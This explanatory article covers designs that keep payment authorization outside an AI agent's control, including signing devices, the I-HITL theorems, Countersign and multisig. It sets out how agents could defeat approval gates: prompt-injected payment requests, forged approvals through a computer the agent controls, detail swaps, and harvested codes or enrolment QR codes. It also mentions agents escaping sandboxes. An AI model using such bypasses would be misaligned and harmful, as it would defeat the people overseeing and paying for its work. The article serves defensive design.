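# Keeping authorization outside the reach of the AI agent that requests it

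## What it means to separate proposing from authorizing

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software, tools and accounts through which it acts. A firm might let an agent read suppliers' invoices, match them against orders and pay them. The agent usually does this with the firm's own credentials, such as a login to the accounting system, a mailbox, and a token that the bank accepts as proof of the firm's consent. With these credentials, the agent can pay a bill as soon as it concludes that the bill is due. Separating proposing from authorizing means that the agent can still request the payment, but only a *signer* can approve it. A signer is a person, group, device or program that can turn the agent's request into an authorized action.

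Accounting departments have long divided work this way, so that the clerk who enters a bill is not the manager who releases the money. A company that uses an AI agent can undo this division without deciding to. The trade publication PYMNTS warns in *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) that giving one AI access to email, procurement, the central accounting software and the payment system can "collapse decades of financial controls into one identity". Bramwell (2026) reported in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* that the payment companies BILL, Visa and Billtrust had already launched the first live pilot in which AI agents initiate and complete approved invoice payments through suppliers' own portals.

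The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up the question in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper open for comment from February to April. Elsewhere, NIST argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, bound to the identity of whoever operates them. This helps an auditor tell the agent's actions from its user's, but it does not by itself separate proposing from authorizing, because an agent whose own credential lets it make payments still proposes and authorizes them in a single step.

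Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, explain why it is dangerous for one agent to both propose and authorize actions, even when the agent isn't malicious. Its credentials often stay valid for a whole session, while its next step depends on documents, messages and web pages written by strangers. Someone can hide instructions in that material and get the agent to act against its user's wishes, an attack known as *prompt injection*. Because the agent already has the authority to act, the attacker only has to redirect it.

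### One payment in four steps

For example, an agent that handles a firm's bills might ask to pay €8,000 to a supplier whose bank details changed last week. If the agent holds the firm's bank token, it sends the order and the money leaves the account. With a separate signer, the request passes through four steps, and a different party controls each one.

The agent controls the proposal. It reads the invoice, looks up the supplier and writes a request that names the payee, account number, amount and purpose. The firm's security staff control the check by running a *policy engine*, a program that compares each request with fixed rules, on a computer that the agent cannot log in to. The program might allow a €200 payment to an account the firm has paid for years. Here the account is new and the sum is large, so the program holds the request at an *approval gate*, a point where an action stops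 until the signer allows it.

The finance manager controls the signature. Her phone shows the amount and the account number, and when she approves, the phone signs that exact order. The bank controls execution. It verifies the signature, checks that nobody has used it before, and pays only the signed order. If the agent swaps the account number after she has approved, the signature no longer matches the order and the bank doesn't pay. European rules already require something similar for online payments. The code a payer enters must be tied to the amount and payee the payer saw, and changing either one invalidates the code.

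The manager still cannot tell from any of this whether the supplier really changed banks. Her phone can correctly show the new account number even if it belongs to a thief who wrote to the firm last week posing as the supplier. So who changed the supplier's record, and whether that change needed approval, matters as much as who signs the payment.

### The agent's reach

Many products already pause and ask before an agent does something serious. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while the agent was running. The paper examines when such a pause is worth anything, starting from the *agent's reach*, the set of places under the agent's control: the computer it runs on and any credentials kept there, its working memory, the tools it can call and the results they return, and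 every channel on which it can read or post, including its chat with the user.

In their view, an approval protects an action only if it is bound to the exact action that then executes and someone who has taken over everything in that set still cannot produce the approval. They say the protection fails if the agent can do any one of six things: read an accepted approval, forge one, answer the request in the signer's place, control what the signer reads, use the approval for a different action, or use it twice. Familiar security devices can fail this test. A passkey, the cryptographic credential that many websites now accept in place of a password, is a sound second factor against a remote thief, but it gives no independence from the agent if it is kept on the computer where the agent runs.

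The separation most often fails when an agent seeks approval in the same chat window where it received the request. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week adversarial study of agents, in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the stranger who had requested the reset, in the same conversation.

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) proves that no cleverer dialogue would have helped. Suppose the finance manager can reach the bank only through a computer that the agent controls, and she and the bank start with no shared secret. The agent sees everything the bank sends her and can send anything she could send. If she declines, the agent can work out the reply she would have given to approve and send that instead. The bank receives the same messages either way. Any procedure in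 this setting that accepts her genuine approval will also accept a forged one, so some trusted party or device has to lie outside the agent's control. *I-HITL* adds that having such a party or device is not enough, since much depends on how it communicates with the manager and the bank.

### Keys, signatures and the devices that hold them

A digital signature lets the bank check an approval that arrives over a channel it does not trust. The manager's phone generates a secret key *sk* and a public key *pk*. To sign a payment order *m*, the phone condenses it into a short digest, *h* = H(*m*), and computes the signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *h*). The bank receives some order *m′* along with *s*, computes the digest of *m′* itself, and accepts the order only if Verify(*pk*, H(*m′*), *s*) succeeds. The check fails if even one digit of the account number has changed since the phone signed the order.

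Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), only the holder of the secret key can sign, while anyone with the public key can verify the signature, so the bank can also prove to a third party where the approval came from. All of this depends on the secret key staying secret. A valid signature shows the bank that the order was signed with the secret key, but not whether the manager read the order.

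Firms that create many digital signatures keep their signing keys in a *hardware security module* (HSM). NIST's glossary entry *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* describes a physical device that safeguards keys, resists intrusion and shows signs of tampering. The key stays inside and the device signs on request, so a thief who copies the firm's disks does not get the key. But if the agent's software can send requests to the module, the agent can have anything signed without ever seeing the key. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) notes a similar limit in a related chip, the trusted platform module, which protects keys and signs with them but cannot by itself guarantee that the data it receives is correct.

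An *enclave* is a region of a processor whose code and data the rest of the computer can neither read nor alter, at least by design, so it can protect a computation as well as a key. The consortium, an industry body, says an enclave should shut out parties including the operating system and the system administrators. *Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas, 2016) describes Intel's version, which aims to keep its guarantees even if all the privileged software on the machine is malicious. A firm could run its policy engine in an enclave to protect the rules from an agent that had taken over the rest of the machine. Whoever controls the machine could still switch it off, and the enclave would still enforce a badly written rule.

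At enrolment, when the bank first records a public key under the manager's name, it needs to know that the matching private key is in her phone and not in a file the agent created. The usual way to establish this is *attestation*, a signed statement, traceable to the manufacturer, of which key or code a device holds. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the process into three roles. An attester (the phone) produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party (the bank) decides what to do with the result. The evidence can also cover whether the owner can copy the key out of the device, which matters if the bank worries that she might give it to the agent to do her job.

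### Three principles from 1975

The reasoning behind these arrangements is much older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight design principles for shared computers. Its opening example is an airline clerk who may make and cancel reservations but should not be able to print the passenger list. Three of the eight principles matter most here.

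*Least privilege* means that every program and user should have only the rights the job requires. The invoice agent needs to read invoices and submit requests. It doesn't need to edit suppliers' bank details. If it can edit them, it may have made last week's change itself.

*Complete mediation* requires a system to check every access to every protected object. Saltzer and Schroeder included accesses during start-up, recovery and maintenance, and they were wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier check, as an "always allow" button does. They also saw that permissions come in layers. A user can get at a file if they are allowed to open it, to change the list of who may open it, or to change who controls that list. Similarly, an agent that isn't allowed to make payments can still make them if it can edit the policy engine's rules.

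*Separation of privilege* is the principle behind a bank's safe-deposit box, which needs two keys to open. Once different people or programs hold the two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. A single signer provides only part of this protection. The agent's failure alone can no longer move the €8,000, but the manager's approval can, so one successful deception of the manager is still enough to move the money. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to examine the design more closely.

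### Which agent, and which failure

How much a signer must withstand depends on the agent making the request. Breckenridge and colleagues name three weaknesses of present agents (hallucination, prompt injection and misalignment), and each exposes the signer to a different threat.

An agent that only makes mistakes might pay an invoice twice or copy an old account number. It isn't trying to get past the gate, and a manager who compares the request with the invoice has a fair chance of catching the mistake. When prompt injection steers the agent, a human adversary chose the account number and very likely the explanation that comes with it. An agent that skillfully pursues its own ends is worse still, because it can study the gate from the inside. Kodathala and colleagues assume an agent this hostile in their threat model, whatever made it hostile. It picks every word the signer hears from it,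 retries after refusals, floods her with requests, splits a large payment into small ones and tries to swap the details after she has agreed.

Evidence about one of these agents does not automatically apply to another. Suresh and Gao assume that an attacker may control what the agent reads but cannot bypass the interface through which the agent uses its tools. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the agent has taken over the user's whole computer. They justify this harsher assumption by citing agents that have already escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. A defence that works perfectly under Suresh and Gao's assumption may offer little protection if the agent controls the computer.

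Against any of these agents, a separation can fail in two ways. First, the signer may be led to approve the action. The manager might sign for the €8,000 because the request looks routine, the explanation persuades her, or it is the fortieth request that afternoon. Second, the action may happen without her signature because the agent found a stored password, a second payment route or a flaw in the device. Substitution is a case of the second failure. If she approved one account number and the bank paid another, nobody signed the payment that was made, even though her signature was genuine. The two failures need different repairs, because a clearer screen does not close an unguarded route to the bank, and an unbreakable key does not help a manager who has been deceived.

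People who design these systems disagree about which failure to fear more, and hold roughly five positions. Some, including Breckenridge and colleagues, want a person to approve each consequential action on a separate device, since software alone cannot press a physical button. Others would require approval from several signers with separate keys (*multisig*), so that deceiving one of them is not enough. Suresh and Gao would have a program check every request against fixed limits and issue a *capability*, an unforgeable token good only for a stated use, because they think authorization should not depend on reasoning that an attacker may have corrupted. Those who favour a second AI model as approver argue that fixed rules cannot judge context and that agents produce more requests than people can read carefully. Sceptics think no separate signer is enough, because a capable agent can do harm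 through actions that nobody thought to guard or requests that any reasonable signer would approve.

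## The case for a person signing on a separate device

A hardware wallet is a pocket-sized device with its own screen, buttons or touchscreen, and a chip that stores secret keys. People who own cryptocurrency use them because malware on a laptop can copy a key kept there and empty the account. Manufacturers now cite AI agents as another reason to own one. An agent can find a bill, prepare the payment and send it to the device for signing, but the device signs only after its owner has read the payment on its screen and confirmed it by hand.

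Ledger's *Don't Give the Agent the Keys* (2026), an essay by Ian Rogers, an executive at the wallet maker, argues for this by analogy with credit cards. A card number identifies an account but doesn't show who is using it, so the card industry added a check at the moment of purchase. Rogers thinks schemes that only give each agent an identity repeat the mistake of relying on identification alone. A log may record that his agent sent the money without recording that someone else told it to, which is the fact that matters. He would put the check at the moment of payment and outside the AI model, because the model's behaviour is probabilistic.

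His slogan is "Agents propose. Humans sign," but he doesn't require a person to sign every payment. The owner may also set rules on secure hardware, which work like the firm's policy engine. Payments within the rules go through without her, and only the rest wait for her signature.

Ledger (2026) released a toolkit for approving agents' requests on a separate device in June, after a private preview with more than 1,000 agents. The company promises that a compromised agent can ask the device for a signature but can't get one without the owner. Its developer page describes a queue where an agent leaves proposals for the owner to approve later. In one example, the agent finds a flight to Lisbon for under $300 and the owner confirms the exact card charge on her device. Ledger warns on the same page that these tools are in early development. Trezor (2026), another wallet maker, calls its wallet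 the "final source of truth" about what the owner is signing, whatever the computer shows. *Humans Still Matter* (2026), from the wallet maker OneKey, predicts that agents will make hardware wallets more important.

All three companies sell the devices, so their agreement is weak evidence by itself. Any safety a wallet adds over a bare chip comes from its screen and button, because a chip that only stores the key will, like a hardware security module, sign whatever an agent with access sends it. That includes a request that a stranger planted in a document the agent read, as Sambrook and Sovio point out in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026).

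Breckenridge and colleagues make the most careful case for having a person sign on a separate device, with definitions and proofs. They aren't selling wallets, and their prototype also runs on ordinary phones, but they have some ties to the cryptocurrency industry. Ari Juels, one of the five, is chief scientist at the blockchain company Chainlink Labs, and a programme run by Ripple, another blockchain company, helped fund the work.

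### Four parties and four kinds of channel

The model has a *human*, a *platform*, a *service* and sometimes a *trusted entity*. In the invoice example, the human is the finance manager, the service is the bank, and the platform is her computer, all of which the agent controls. The trusted entity is anything honest that the agent doesn't control, such as a hardware wallet, a phone, a secure chip inside the computer, or a bank branch that she visits in person.

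Messages travel between these parties over channels, and each channel has one of four labels according to what the agent can do to it:

- *Insecure*: the agent reads every message and can change messages or insert its own.
- *Authentic*: the agent reads every message but can't change or insert any.
- *Confidential*: the agent learns nothing about the messages but can insert its own.
- *Secure*: the channel is both authentic and confidential.

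An authentic channel is roughly like a signed postcard, and a confidential channel is roughly like a locked letterbox, since anybody can drop a letter in but only the owner can read it. The agent can block or delay messages on every channel, even a secure one, so the model offers no assurance that an approved payment will go through, only that an unapproved one won't.

A protocol in this model has three parts. *Enroll* gives the bank a verification key, *vk*. *Approve(m)* gives the bank a proof, *π*, that the human approved the message *m*. *Verify(vk, m, π)* returns 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Breckenridge and colleagues require two properties.

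*Completeness* means that the bank accepts a payment if everyone follows the protocol, the agent doesn't interfere, and the human agrees. Without this requirement, a bank that refused every payment would count as safe.

*Approval-binding* means that the agent can produce a message *m\** and a proof *π\** with *Verify(vk, m\*, π\*)* = 1 only if the human has seen and approved a request for *m\**. This must hold even if the agent interferes during enrolment, opens any number of approval sessions at once, and chooses which requests the human accepts. Getting the manager to approve a hundred small payments would not help it produce a proof for the €8,000 one. The definition assumes that nobody can forge a signature or guess a secret.

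### Why no protocol works through the agent's computer alone

Theorem 4 states that no protocol can be both complete and approval-binding if approvals travel only through the agent's own computer, because the agent can forge them. In the proof, the agent simulates the manager without contacting her, by running a program that follows her steps in the protocol and agrees to the payment. Completeness requires the bank to accept an honest session in which she says yes. The simulated session looks the same to the bank, so the bank accepts it too.

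The result would hold even if the manager could do cryptography in her head, because she starts with no secret and the agent sees any secret that reaches her later. The theorem doesn't cover a password she had agreed with the bank beforehand, but such a password wouldn't help for long, because she would have to type it into the agent's computer.

Adding a trusted device makes a sound protocol possible, but only if the device is connected in the right way. Writing H for the human, T for the trusted entity and S for the service, Theorem 7 gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient:

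- **Between person and device:** the channel T→H is confidential or secure, or the channel H→T is authentic or secure.
- **Between device and service:** the channel S→T is confidential or secure, or the channel T→S is authentic or secure.

The device must either show the manager something the agent can't read or receive something from her that the agent can't fake. Otherwise, the agent can impersonate her to the device. The same requirement applies between the device and the bank. If it isn't met, the agent can impersonate the device to the bank, and the bank will enrol the agent's key.

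A set of working procedures proves that the conditions suffice. If the agent can't fake the manager's input, the manager sends the payment order to the device, which signs it. If the agent can't read the device's screen, the device shows her the order and a fresh code. She types both into her computer, the agent passes them on, and the device signs only if they match its own record. The agent sees the code once she types it, but the code works only for that order. Enrolment can be done in two similar ways. The device can send its public key over a channel the agent can't forge, or the bank can send a temporary secret over a channel the agent can't read, and the device uses that secret to authenticate its key.

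### Which devices meet the conditions

Applying the theorem requires working out which channels a real device provides. Breckenridge and colleagues call a display *trusted* if the agent can't show the person a request that seems to come from the device, and *private* if the agent can't read it. An input is trusted if software can't simulate it. A keypad can carry a whole message, but a button carries a single bit. Pressing the button shows that the person agreed but not what she agreed to, which a trusted display can establish.

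The bank relies on the device's key, so it needs evidence, usually an attestation, that the key is in the device. It may also need to know that the key is *encumbered*, which means that the owner cannot copy it out or otherwise let the agent use it.

The table gives their verdicts. A guarantee is strong if it holds even when the owner tries to let the agent approve in her place, and weak if it holds only when she doesn't try.

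| Device or method | Trusted display | Trusted input | Service can verify where the key is | Owner cannot pass the key on | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman (bank-issued token with screen and keypad) | yes | yes | yes | yes | strong |
| Ledger wallet with the Countersign app | yes | yes | yes | yes | strong |
| Phone with the Countersign app | yes | yes | yes | yes | strong (on an iPhone, only if the operating system is intact) |
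| Bank-card reader with card | yes | yes | yes | no | weak |
| FIDO2 key without a screen | no | yes | yes | yes | none |
| World app | yes | no | yes | yes | none |
| Push-approval app, such as Duo Mobile | yes | yes | no | yes | none |
| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | no | no | no | no | none |
| Code sent by text message or email | no | no | no | no | none |

Perhaps the most surprising verdict is that a FIDO2 key doesn't stop the agent from tricking the key's owner into signing the wrong payment, since security staff regard these keys as among the best protection against phishing. FIDO2 is a login standard, and a typical key for it, such as a YubiKey, is a small piece of hardware that signs when its owner touches it. The bank can verify that the signing key is stored in the hardware and can't be extracted. But the owner has to rely on her computer to tell her what she is signing.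 The agent can display "€200 to the usual supplier" on her laptop while it sends the key a request to sign an €8,000 payment. If she touches the key, the bank receives a genuine signature for the €8,000 payment.

Vendors are selling security keys for this purpose. In March 2026, Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, joined IBM and the login company Auth0 in offering approval by key for high-value payments and the onboarding of new suppliers. In July, Yubico launched new firmware, YubiKey 5.8, which it says extends the keys from logins to approvals of agents' work. Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 Ships Hardware-Backed Authorization for AI Agent Workflows* describes the result as proof that a physically present human signed off on a specific action. The touch proves that somebody was present, which is enough to stop an agent from acting entirely alone, and the signature covers a specific action. But neither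 proves that the person saw an accurate description of that action, which would require a screen that the agent can't control. The key has no screen.

An agent that can open the mailbox can read an emailed code, and agents have passed approval gates this way in tests. Authenticator apps show their codes on a phone, but they compute them from a secret that usually appears as a QR code on the computer's screen during enrolment. An agent that reads the QR code can compute every later code. Even an agent that hasn't read it can misuse a code the manager types, because the code isn't tied to a particular payment and the agent can use it to approve a different one.

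Push-approval apps come closer. In its strictest configuration, Duo Mobile shows the action on the phone and requires a fingerprint or face scan. But during enrolment an activation code appears on the computer, and an agent that reads it can register its own key. The World app, part of a project that identifies people by iris scan, has a sound key but accepts a tap on the screen as approval. Phone agents can simulate that tap with the accessibility tools they use to operate other apps. If the phone's hardware also signed a record of whether a biometric check took place, as a draft specification proposes, the app could meet the strong standard for actions registered in advance.

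A bank-card reader is a calculator-like device that some banks give customers for online payments. The manager inserts her card, types her PIN and the payment details on the reader's own keypad, and copies the resulting code into her computer. The card carries no attestation, but the bank doesn't need one because it wrote the key onto the card and posted the card to her. The reader keeps authorization out of the agent's reach as long as she is honest, but if she leaves the card in a reader connected to the computer and tells the agent her PIN, the agent can approve payments by itself.

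Ledger's devices have the right parts, but Breckenridge and colleagues found that no app Ledger ships combines them as the strong guarantee requires. An ordinary wallet still stops an agent that has no help from its owner. For the strong guarantee, the service also needs proof that the approval key is inside a genuine device and that no copy exists. Cryptocurrency wallets normally let the owner write down a recovery phrase that can rebuild the keys, which is sensible for protecting savings but means the service can't rule out a copy.

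### How Countersign enrols a device and approves an action

The group built *Countersign* to show that ordinary equipment can meet the conditions. It has versions for Android, iPhone and Ledger. The core logic is about 1,000 lines of code on the service's side and about 150 in each app. The group tested all three versions end to end on real devices.

On Android, enrolment begins when the service sends the phone a fresh challenge. The phone generates a key pair in its secure hardware and returns the public key with a chain of certificates leading back to Google. The service uses the certificates to check that the private key can't leave the hardware, that the right app created it, and that every use requires a biometric check. A separate statement signed by Google, tied to the same challenge, indicates whether the system software is unmodified and whether the app is the one that Google distributes.

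When a payment needs approval, the service sends the text of the order to the app, which displays it. The app blocks other programs from drawing over the screen and checks that nothing covers its window. The manager reads the order and presents her fingerprint. The sensor reports to the secure hardware, not the operating system, so an agent can't fake the reading in software. The key then signs the exact text on the screen, and the service verifies the signature and a fresh statement from Google about the phone.

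The Ledger version follows the same steps with different parts. It signs with a key that never leaves the device's secure chip, and the Ledger system software ties each signature to the Countersign app. The manager confirms by pressing both buttons on the Nano X, or by holding her finger on the touchscreen of the larger models. Since the agent can't run code on the device, it can't read or alter the screen.

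Signing on a phone also depends on the phone's operating system. The secure hardware registers that a fingerprint matched, but not what was on the screen at the time, so an agent that took over the operating system could show the person one order while the key signed another. Android used to have a feature, Protected Confirmation, in which isolated hardware drew the prompt and signed a record of what it had displayed. Google deprecated it because few developers used it and it was expensive to maintain.

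An attestation also describes the phone only at one moment. On Android, Countersign requests a new attestation with each approval, but that attestation relies on a check of the system software made when the phone started, so it can miss a later break-in. Apple offers no comparable evidence that an iPhone's operating system is intact, and the only evidence of the biometric requirement on an iPhone is the app's own claim. The service has to assume that nobody has tampered with the iPhone, and it can't renew its evidence after enrolment.

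Losing the device causes problems in every version of the scheme. Countersign doesn't back up the key, because an owner who could restore it elsewhere could also give it to the agent. She therefore has to enrol again. Attestation proves that the new key is in a genuine phone, but not that the phone belongs to the finance manager, so a thief who managed to enrol his own genuine phone in her name would pass every other check. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the service has already linked the phone to her, for example in a login session from before the agent gained control of the computer.

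Ledger and the academics disagree about whether phones are secure enough for signing. Rogers writes that a device that may also hold browsers, messaging apps and malware can't securely sign an important transaction. Breckenridge and colleagues grant that a Ledger requires trusting less software, but they also rate an Android phone with an intact operating system as strong. If the agent is confined to the manager's laptop, her phone can serve as the separate device, and she already carries it. If she has also installed an agent that operates her phone, Rogers's objection is much stronger, because the protection then depends on that agent not breaking the operating system. Kodathala and colleagues, however, found no measurable gain from a second device in experiments where the agent's own computer had a trustworthy confirmation screen, though an agent in full control of the computer would leave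 no such screen.

### When the person wants the agent to approve

A person who has to approve an agent's requests may find the task tedious and want to avoid it, whereas most security research assumes that the user wants to be secure. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that users give it more autonomy as they gain experience. Claude Code offers automatic approval as a setting, but a finance manager with forty requests to clear might look for a way to automate approval even in a system without that setting.

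Under a weak guarantee, a user can still give the agent the means to approve payments, for example by handing over her card and PIN or typing a wallet's recovery phrase into the computer. The bank would then receive approvals from the agent that look exactly like hers. If a payment went wrong, she could say that the agent had hijacked her approval, and the bank could not tell whether this was true.

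A strong guarantee holds whatever the signer does with the device's settings, so she must not be able to export the key, register a second device that the agent operates, or switch off the fingerprint check. She can still approve a fraudulent payment, but she can't credibly blame the agent for it. The definition allows one kind of sharing, in which she has to pass each request to the agent by hand. Breckenridge and colleagues count this as seeing and approving the request.

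They also assume that agents can't touch things. An owner could rig up a motor to press the buttons for her, which might not be very hard with a Ledger. A fingerprint is harder to delegate to a machine and, unlike a button, also prevents her from lending the device to a colleague. Breckenridge and colleagues accept the risk because building such a contraption takes effort, and its owner could hardly claim afterwards that she didn't know about it.

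Whether a firm needs the strong guarantee depends on whom it distrusts. A small business whose owner approves her own payments needs protection only from the agent, and a card reader provides that. A company that has promised its auditors that a manager approves every large payment also needs protection from a manager who would rather not review them. Regulators are in a similar position. Breckenridge and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight without specifying how to prove that it took place. A strong approval would be evidence that a person approved the action, but not that she paid attention.

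### What the model leaves out

The theorems establish that a request for the payment appeared before the manager and that she confirmed it. They don't cover whether she read the request, understood it or approves everything by habit. The model also leaves out the request's wording, which is a practical problem for wallets because a trustworthy screen can still show a request that its owner can't understand. Ledger's *Clear Signing overview* describes "blind signing", in which a wallet can't decode a transaction and its owner approves a screen of unreadable data. Newer software translates the data into plain language, but Trezor's version, for example, works only for contracts listed in a shared registry.

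Breckenridge and colleagues also assume that the service is honest, carries out exactly what the person approved, and protects the right actions. An agent doesn't violate approval-binding if it finds an unprotected route to the money, or if it lets some approvals through and blocks others. Blocking only some could do harm when several payments belong together. Their definition doesn't cover repetition either, so a proof for one payment would verify again for an identical payment unless the order contains a number that the service never reuses. Finally, customers can't add this protection themselves, because the service has to be rebuilt to require the proofs.

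That last requirement affects the firm with the €8,000 invoice. If its bank accepts Countersign approvals, the manager enrols her phone with the bank. If not, the firm can move its bank token to a separate machine that the agent can't log in to, and set that machine to require her signature before it contacts the bank. This protects the payment only if the agent has no other access to the account.

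The agent then submits the payment, and her phone shows the amount, the supplier's name, the new account number and a unique order number. The agent can show her anything on the laptop, including a message that this is the usual €200. It can also resubmit the request after she refuses, or hold back her approval so that the supplier doesn't get paid. But it can't obtain a valid signature for the payment without her fingerprint.

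She could check whether the new account belongs to the supplier by calling a number from an old contract, since the agent or a thief may have supplied the one on the invoice. The firm could also require her signature for any change to a supplier's bank details, so that she would have had to check the account last week, before there was a bill to pay. But if a forged letter had convinced her then, she would have signed the change, and she would probably sign the payment too.

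## The case for splitting authority among several signers

A finance manager who approves large payments alone can send the firm's money to the wrong person, even with a flawless signing device. She might misread an account number, take a bribe or believe a forged letter. If the payment needs a second signature, a thief has to deceive or bribe two people, and a colleague has a chance to catch the manager's mistake or fraud.

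Nuclear forces, accountants and the people who run the internet's naming system split authority this way long before AI agents existed, and their experience is also the best evidence of how the practice fails.

### Launch crews and locked weapons

The Minuteman is a US nuclear missile that sits in an underground silo. Two officers in a control centre, also underground, look after ten of them. The US National Park Service, which preserves a former launch site in South Dakota, describes the launch procedure in *Countdown to Doomsday*:

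1. A coded order arrives over the loudspeaker. Both officers check it against a sealed code from a safe. The safe has two locks, visible in the U.S. Air Force's photograph *MAF life*, and each officer can open only one.
2. Each officer takes one of two launch keys and inserts it in a separate console.
3. The commander reads out the codes, and the deputy verifies and repeats them.
4. The officers turn their keys in unison. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person can't turn both.
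5. A second "vote" has to come from another control centre or an airborne command post.

The Minuteman control centre was a "no-lone zone". According to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile*, anyone who entered needed a companion who could detect erratic behaviour or attempted sabotage. The companion therefore had to know the work, and by that standard a colleague who signs supplier payments without knowing the suppliers doesn't count as a second signer.

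Only the president could order a launch, and the two officers checked that the order was genuine. Similarly, a firm could have two clerks verify the manager's signature before releasing a payment. That would stop a dishonest clerk, but if a thief had deceived the manager into signing, both clerks would correctly confirm her signature and release the payment.

A *permissive action link* is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code. Development began in about 1961, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook on security engineering (2020). President Kennedy's science adviser reported that token American forces were guarding hundreds of US weapons in allied countries. At one airfield, a lone 18-year-old sentry stood near a loaded bomber with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. Kennedy responded in June 1962 by ordering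 technical controls on the roughly 7,000 weapons assigned to NATO commands.

With the lock in place, a person can have the weapon without being able to use it. Similarly, an invoice agent without a signing key can prepare any payment but can't authorize it. Later versions of the lock also disable the weapon after too many wrong codes, so a thief can't keep guessing.

The code is one of three conditions in the American rule of "authorization, environment, intent". The president must have authorized the weapon's use, the weapon must sense the conditions of its flight to a target (such as a missile's free fall), and the officer in command must give an unambiguous signal. Stealing the code is not enough to meet all three conditions, because it doesn't put the weapon in free fall.

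People can still defeat such a lock for convenience. Anderson cites the nuclear expert Bruce Blair's account that the Air Force's Strategic Air Command kept the Minuteman missile code set to eight zeros until 1977, though others dispute what that code controlled.

### Separation of duty in accounting

Anderson's textbook chapter *Banking and Bookkeeping* describes two ways accountants split authority, dual control and functional separation. In dual control, two people authorize the same transaction together, as when two bank managers sign a guarantee. In functional separation, different people handle different parts of a transaction. When a company buys something, a line manager decides to buy, a purchasing clerk places the order, a store clerk records the delivery, an accounts clerk matches the invoice with the order and the delivery, and the accounts manager signs the cheque.

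Functional separation is good at stopping invoices for goods that nobody ordered, because the accounts clerk finds no matching delivery. It's weaker against a genuine invoice with a thief's account number. The order and delivery both match, so the payment goes through unless someone is responsible for checking the bank account. An AI agent that places orders, matches invoices and updates suppliers' records undoes the separation even if it signs nothing.

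In 1987 the computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson turned these practices into a formal model. Certain data, such as a ledger, may change only through approved procedures. Each permission is a triple (*person*, *procedure*, *data*), such as (*clerk*, *enter invoice*, *purchase ledger*). The firm assigns the triples so that nobody can complete a sensitive transaction alone. The system also checks that the books balance and records every change in a log that nobody can rewrite. Only security officers may change the list of permissions.

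Anderson points out that the model keeps the books balanced but doesn't ensure that a transaction is correct. An €8,000 payment to a thief would still balance. He also warns that the separation may exist only in the software's menus, while technical staff can edit the underlying data. An agent with a database login could do the same. At one bank that didn't audit address changes, a cashier found that he could change a customer's address, order an extra card and change the address back. Someone could temporarily change a supplier's bank details in the same way, so that change should require a second person too.

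Anderson would rely most on dual control where fraud takes a long time to discover and the money is hard to recover. A payment to a changed account is one such case, because the firm may not learn of the theft until the real supplier complains about an unpaid bill. Separating duties remains standard practice, and the US Government Accountability Office lists it among the control activities in its *Federal Internal Control Standards* (2025).

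### The key holders of the internet's root zone

The root zone is the top directory of the internet's naming system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. A digital signature on the root zone's keys lets computers check that its entries are genuine, so anyone who controlled the signing key could make false entries appear genuine. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out who may use the key.

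The key stays inside hardware security modules at guarded sites. Three of seven "crypto officers" must insert smartcards to activate a module, and enough of them must stay in the room while it is active. The officers come from separate organisations, none affiliated with the bodies that run the root zone. As APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021) explains, their cards stay in deposit boxes inside a safe, and each box needs two physical keys, one held by the officer and one by the authority.

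All the cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which the authority publishes. The security comes from the boxes, the required attendance and the witnesses, not from the PIN. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one officer describes the job as watching the whole signing and checking seals and serial numbers, as well as holding a key.

The authority also limits what the officers can do together. The key may sign only the root zone's own set of keys (or itself, to prove that the authority holds it), and each signature is valid for at most 21 days. The policy requires the authority to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. That is far too slow for paying bills, but a firm could use a small ceremony of its own for rare events, such as replacing a signer's key.

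### Multisig, secret sharing and threshold signatures

The officers of the root zone unlock a device that contains one complete key. In a *multisig* account, each of *n* signers has a different secret key, and the account acts only when *t* of them have signed the same order. Suppose a bank has recorded the public keys *pk₁* to *pkₙ*. It receives an order *m* with signatures *s₁* to *sₙ*, some of which may be missing, and pays only if

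*Verify(pkᵢ, H(m), sᵢ) = 1* for at least *t* different signers *i*.

If one manager signs an order with the old account number and another signs an order with the new one, the bank makes neither payment because each order has only one signature. The bank can also see who signed. If payments require three of five signatures, the firm can lose two keys and still pay its bills, but any three signers can block every payment by refusing to sign.

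*Secret sharing* splits a single key into pieces. Blakley and Shamir invented it independently in 1979, and the need for backup control of nuclear weapons helped to inspire it. For example, someone who wants any two of three people to be able to recover the secret number 7 can draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 4*x*. Each person receives one of the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two points determine the line and therefore the 7, but one point is not enough because many lines pass through it. If recovery requires *t* shares, a polynomial of degree *t* − 1 replaces the line. Practical schemes do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that fewer than *t* shares reveal nothing about the secret.

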